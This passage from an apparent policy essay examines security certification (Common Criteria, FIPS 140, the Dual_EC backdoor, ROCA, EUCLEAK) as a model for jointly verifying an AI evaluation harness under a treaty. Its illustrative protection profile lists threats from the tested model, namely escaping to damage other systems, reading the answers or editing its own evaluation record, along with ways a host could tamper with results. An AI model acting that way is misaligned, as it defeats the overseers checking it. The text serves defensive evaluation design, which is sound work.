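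According to NinjaLab, the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. If each evaluation had independently had a 5% chance of finding it, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been under 2%. But the evaluations were probably far from independent, because a laboratory that examines a smart card normally relies on the existing certificate for the chip inside it, and the European laboratories worked from the same catalogue of attacks.

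### A suspect standard

A product can also follow its standard perfectly and be unsafe because of a fault in the standard. Dual_EC is a method of generating random numbers that NIST published in 2006. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. The generator keeps a secret number s. In simplified form, it outputs the horizontal coordinate of sQ, and the horizontal coordinate of sP becomes its next secret. Suppose that whoever chose the points made P equal to dQ and kept the number d. That person could recover sQ from a single output and calculate

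d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

which gives the next secret and every later output. The real generator removes 16 bits from each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. In 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had influenced the standard. NIST then advised against using Dual_EC and later withdrew it. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knows d.

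The United States and Canada have a separate programme, FIPS 140, for validating encryption products, and it checked whether a product followed the standard. The standard explained how to generate new points, but a maker that wanted validation had to use the published ones, which people came to suspect. In a treaty harness, the two states should generate every such constant jointly, as they would the random seed, or publish a derivation that leaves no room for choice.

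### Certificates and later vulnerabilities

ROCA and EUCLEAK are famous partly because they are unusual. For a broader picture, Janovsky and colleagues matched 5,356 current and expired certificates with the main American vulnerability database. They found at least one vulnerability for 362 of the products, about 7%. This is probably an underestimate, because the database omits many flaws. They excluded smart cards from the detailed analysis because that industry rarely reports to the database.

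About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. The other 41% were already public, though some of those products may have included a fix. Products with higher assurance levels did not have noticeably fewer vulnerabilities (a correlation of −0.02), but the vulnerabilities they had were somewhat less severe on average (−0.28). Janovsky and colleagues call correlations of this size strong, which overstates them. The correlation also doesn't show that the extra checking reduced severity, because companies that pay for a higher level may also write better software.

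Defenders of the Common Criteria reply that critics expect too much, because a certificate covers only one version in one configuration, against the threats in its security target. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* states that a certificate is neither an endorsement nor a warranty. This is a fair answer when a flaw appears in a later version or in a part that nobody evaluated, but it does not answer ROCA well because, as Patel notes, the evaluations of the affected products did claim resistance to highly capable attackers.

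Because a product is evaluated against its security target, makers have a reason to claim very little in it. Janovsky and colleagues mention a certified network camera whose security target included the assumption that no attacker could connect anything to its local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the network connection. Under a treaty, a host could similarly have the security target include the assumption that the host's own machines can be trusted.

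### An illustrative protection profile

Two states could prevent this by writing the protection profile together. The outline below is an illustration, and no government is known to have written such a profile. The outlined profile covers the harness, the scorer and the device that releases the result from the 400-task test, but not the inference engine, the accelerators or the weights.

| Part of the profile | For the host | For the monitor |
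|---|---|---|
| Assets | Weights, inference methods, details of the site | Secret tasks, a true score, a complete record |
| Attacker | The monitor's state, with the source code and years to prepare | The host's state, with the source code and the machines |
| Threats | The harness hides data in the result, its timing or its signature | The host alters the harness, discards runs or cuts attempts short |
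| Threat from the model | It escapes and damages other systems | It reads the answers or edits its own record |
| Assumptions | Guards search everyone who leaves | The host has loaded the declared weights |
| How the parties check them | The host controls the outer door | Trusted hardware hashes the weights and replays the replies |
| Required functions | Release one whole number from 0 to 400 at a fixed time, and nothing else | Give every attempt a number, and a pass, a failure or a listed error |
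| Required refusals | Refuse to start if a network is connected | Refuse to start if a hash is wrong or the list of hashes is missing |

This profile needs the row on checking assumptions because one party often has to assume things that the other party controls. An ordinary profile can leave the buyer to make sure its assumptions hold.

Each requirement also needs a test. The ND iTC (2025), a group from industry, governments, laboratories and universities, publishes tests in a supporting document alongside its profile for network equipment, and the two states could do the same. One requirement might be that the harness records a timeout only when an attempt reaches the agreed token limit. A laboratory would feed in recordings of attempts that stop one token short of the limit, and the harness should report an error for each. A harness that turned successes into timeouts would fail this test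 unless it could detect the test.

Refusals are harder to prove than successes. Patel explains that when a device correctly rejects a password over an encrypted connection, the evaluator's recording shows that the connection closed but not why. The harness should therefore record a reason for each refusal, using the information barrier's short list of error codes.

The profile would work much less well for a testing agent or an AI scorer. Patel observes that evaluators work through lists, such as the encryption options a product claims, but there is no such list for a model's learned behaviour. Nobody has settled what to require of such a component or how to test for it. Trials on known models would measure the component's performance but could not check everything it might do.

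### Joint evaluation by both states' laboratories

The two states could also replace recognition with joint evaluation, in which laboratories from both examine the same tool:

1. The governments agree on the profile and on a test for each requirement.
2. Each chooses and pays its own laboratory.
3. Both laboratories confirm that they have the same source code by comparing hashes.
4. Each runs the agreed tests and then attacks the tool with methods that it keeps to itself.
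5. A laboratory that finds a fault shows the other how to reproduce it, but not how it found it.
6. Once both laboratories are satisfied, both governments sign the hash of the program.

Neither government would have to trust the other's laboratory or intelligence service. The private attacks in step 4 would also make the two laboratories less likely to share a blind spot. The shared catalogue may have encouraged such a blind spot in the case of EUCLEAK.

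Mutual recognition is attractive mainly because it saves money. sec-certs' *Common Criteria* listed 6,995 certificates by September 2026, and repeating each evaluation in dozens of countries would be very wasteful. A treaty might need only one test harness, in which case recognition would save much less. Even if a second evaluation cost a million dollars, that would be little compared with the cost of guarding a test site.

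Joint evaluation would be slower, since every significant change would have to pass both laboratories. Either state could also obstruct the process by never declaring itself satisfied. The parties could limit this by requiring a laboratory that objects to identify the unmet requirement and demonstrate the failure. As in a joint code review, a laboratory could still keep a flaw it found secret.

Recognition could still be useful to other members of a treaty. Kenya, for example, could accept the harness without evaluating it, and would have better reason to do so if both American and Chinese laboratories had signed it than if only one had. It would still have to worry about faults that benefited both countries.
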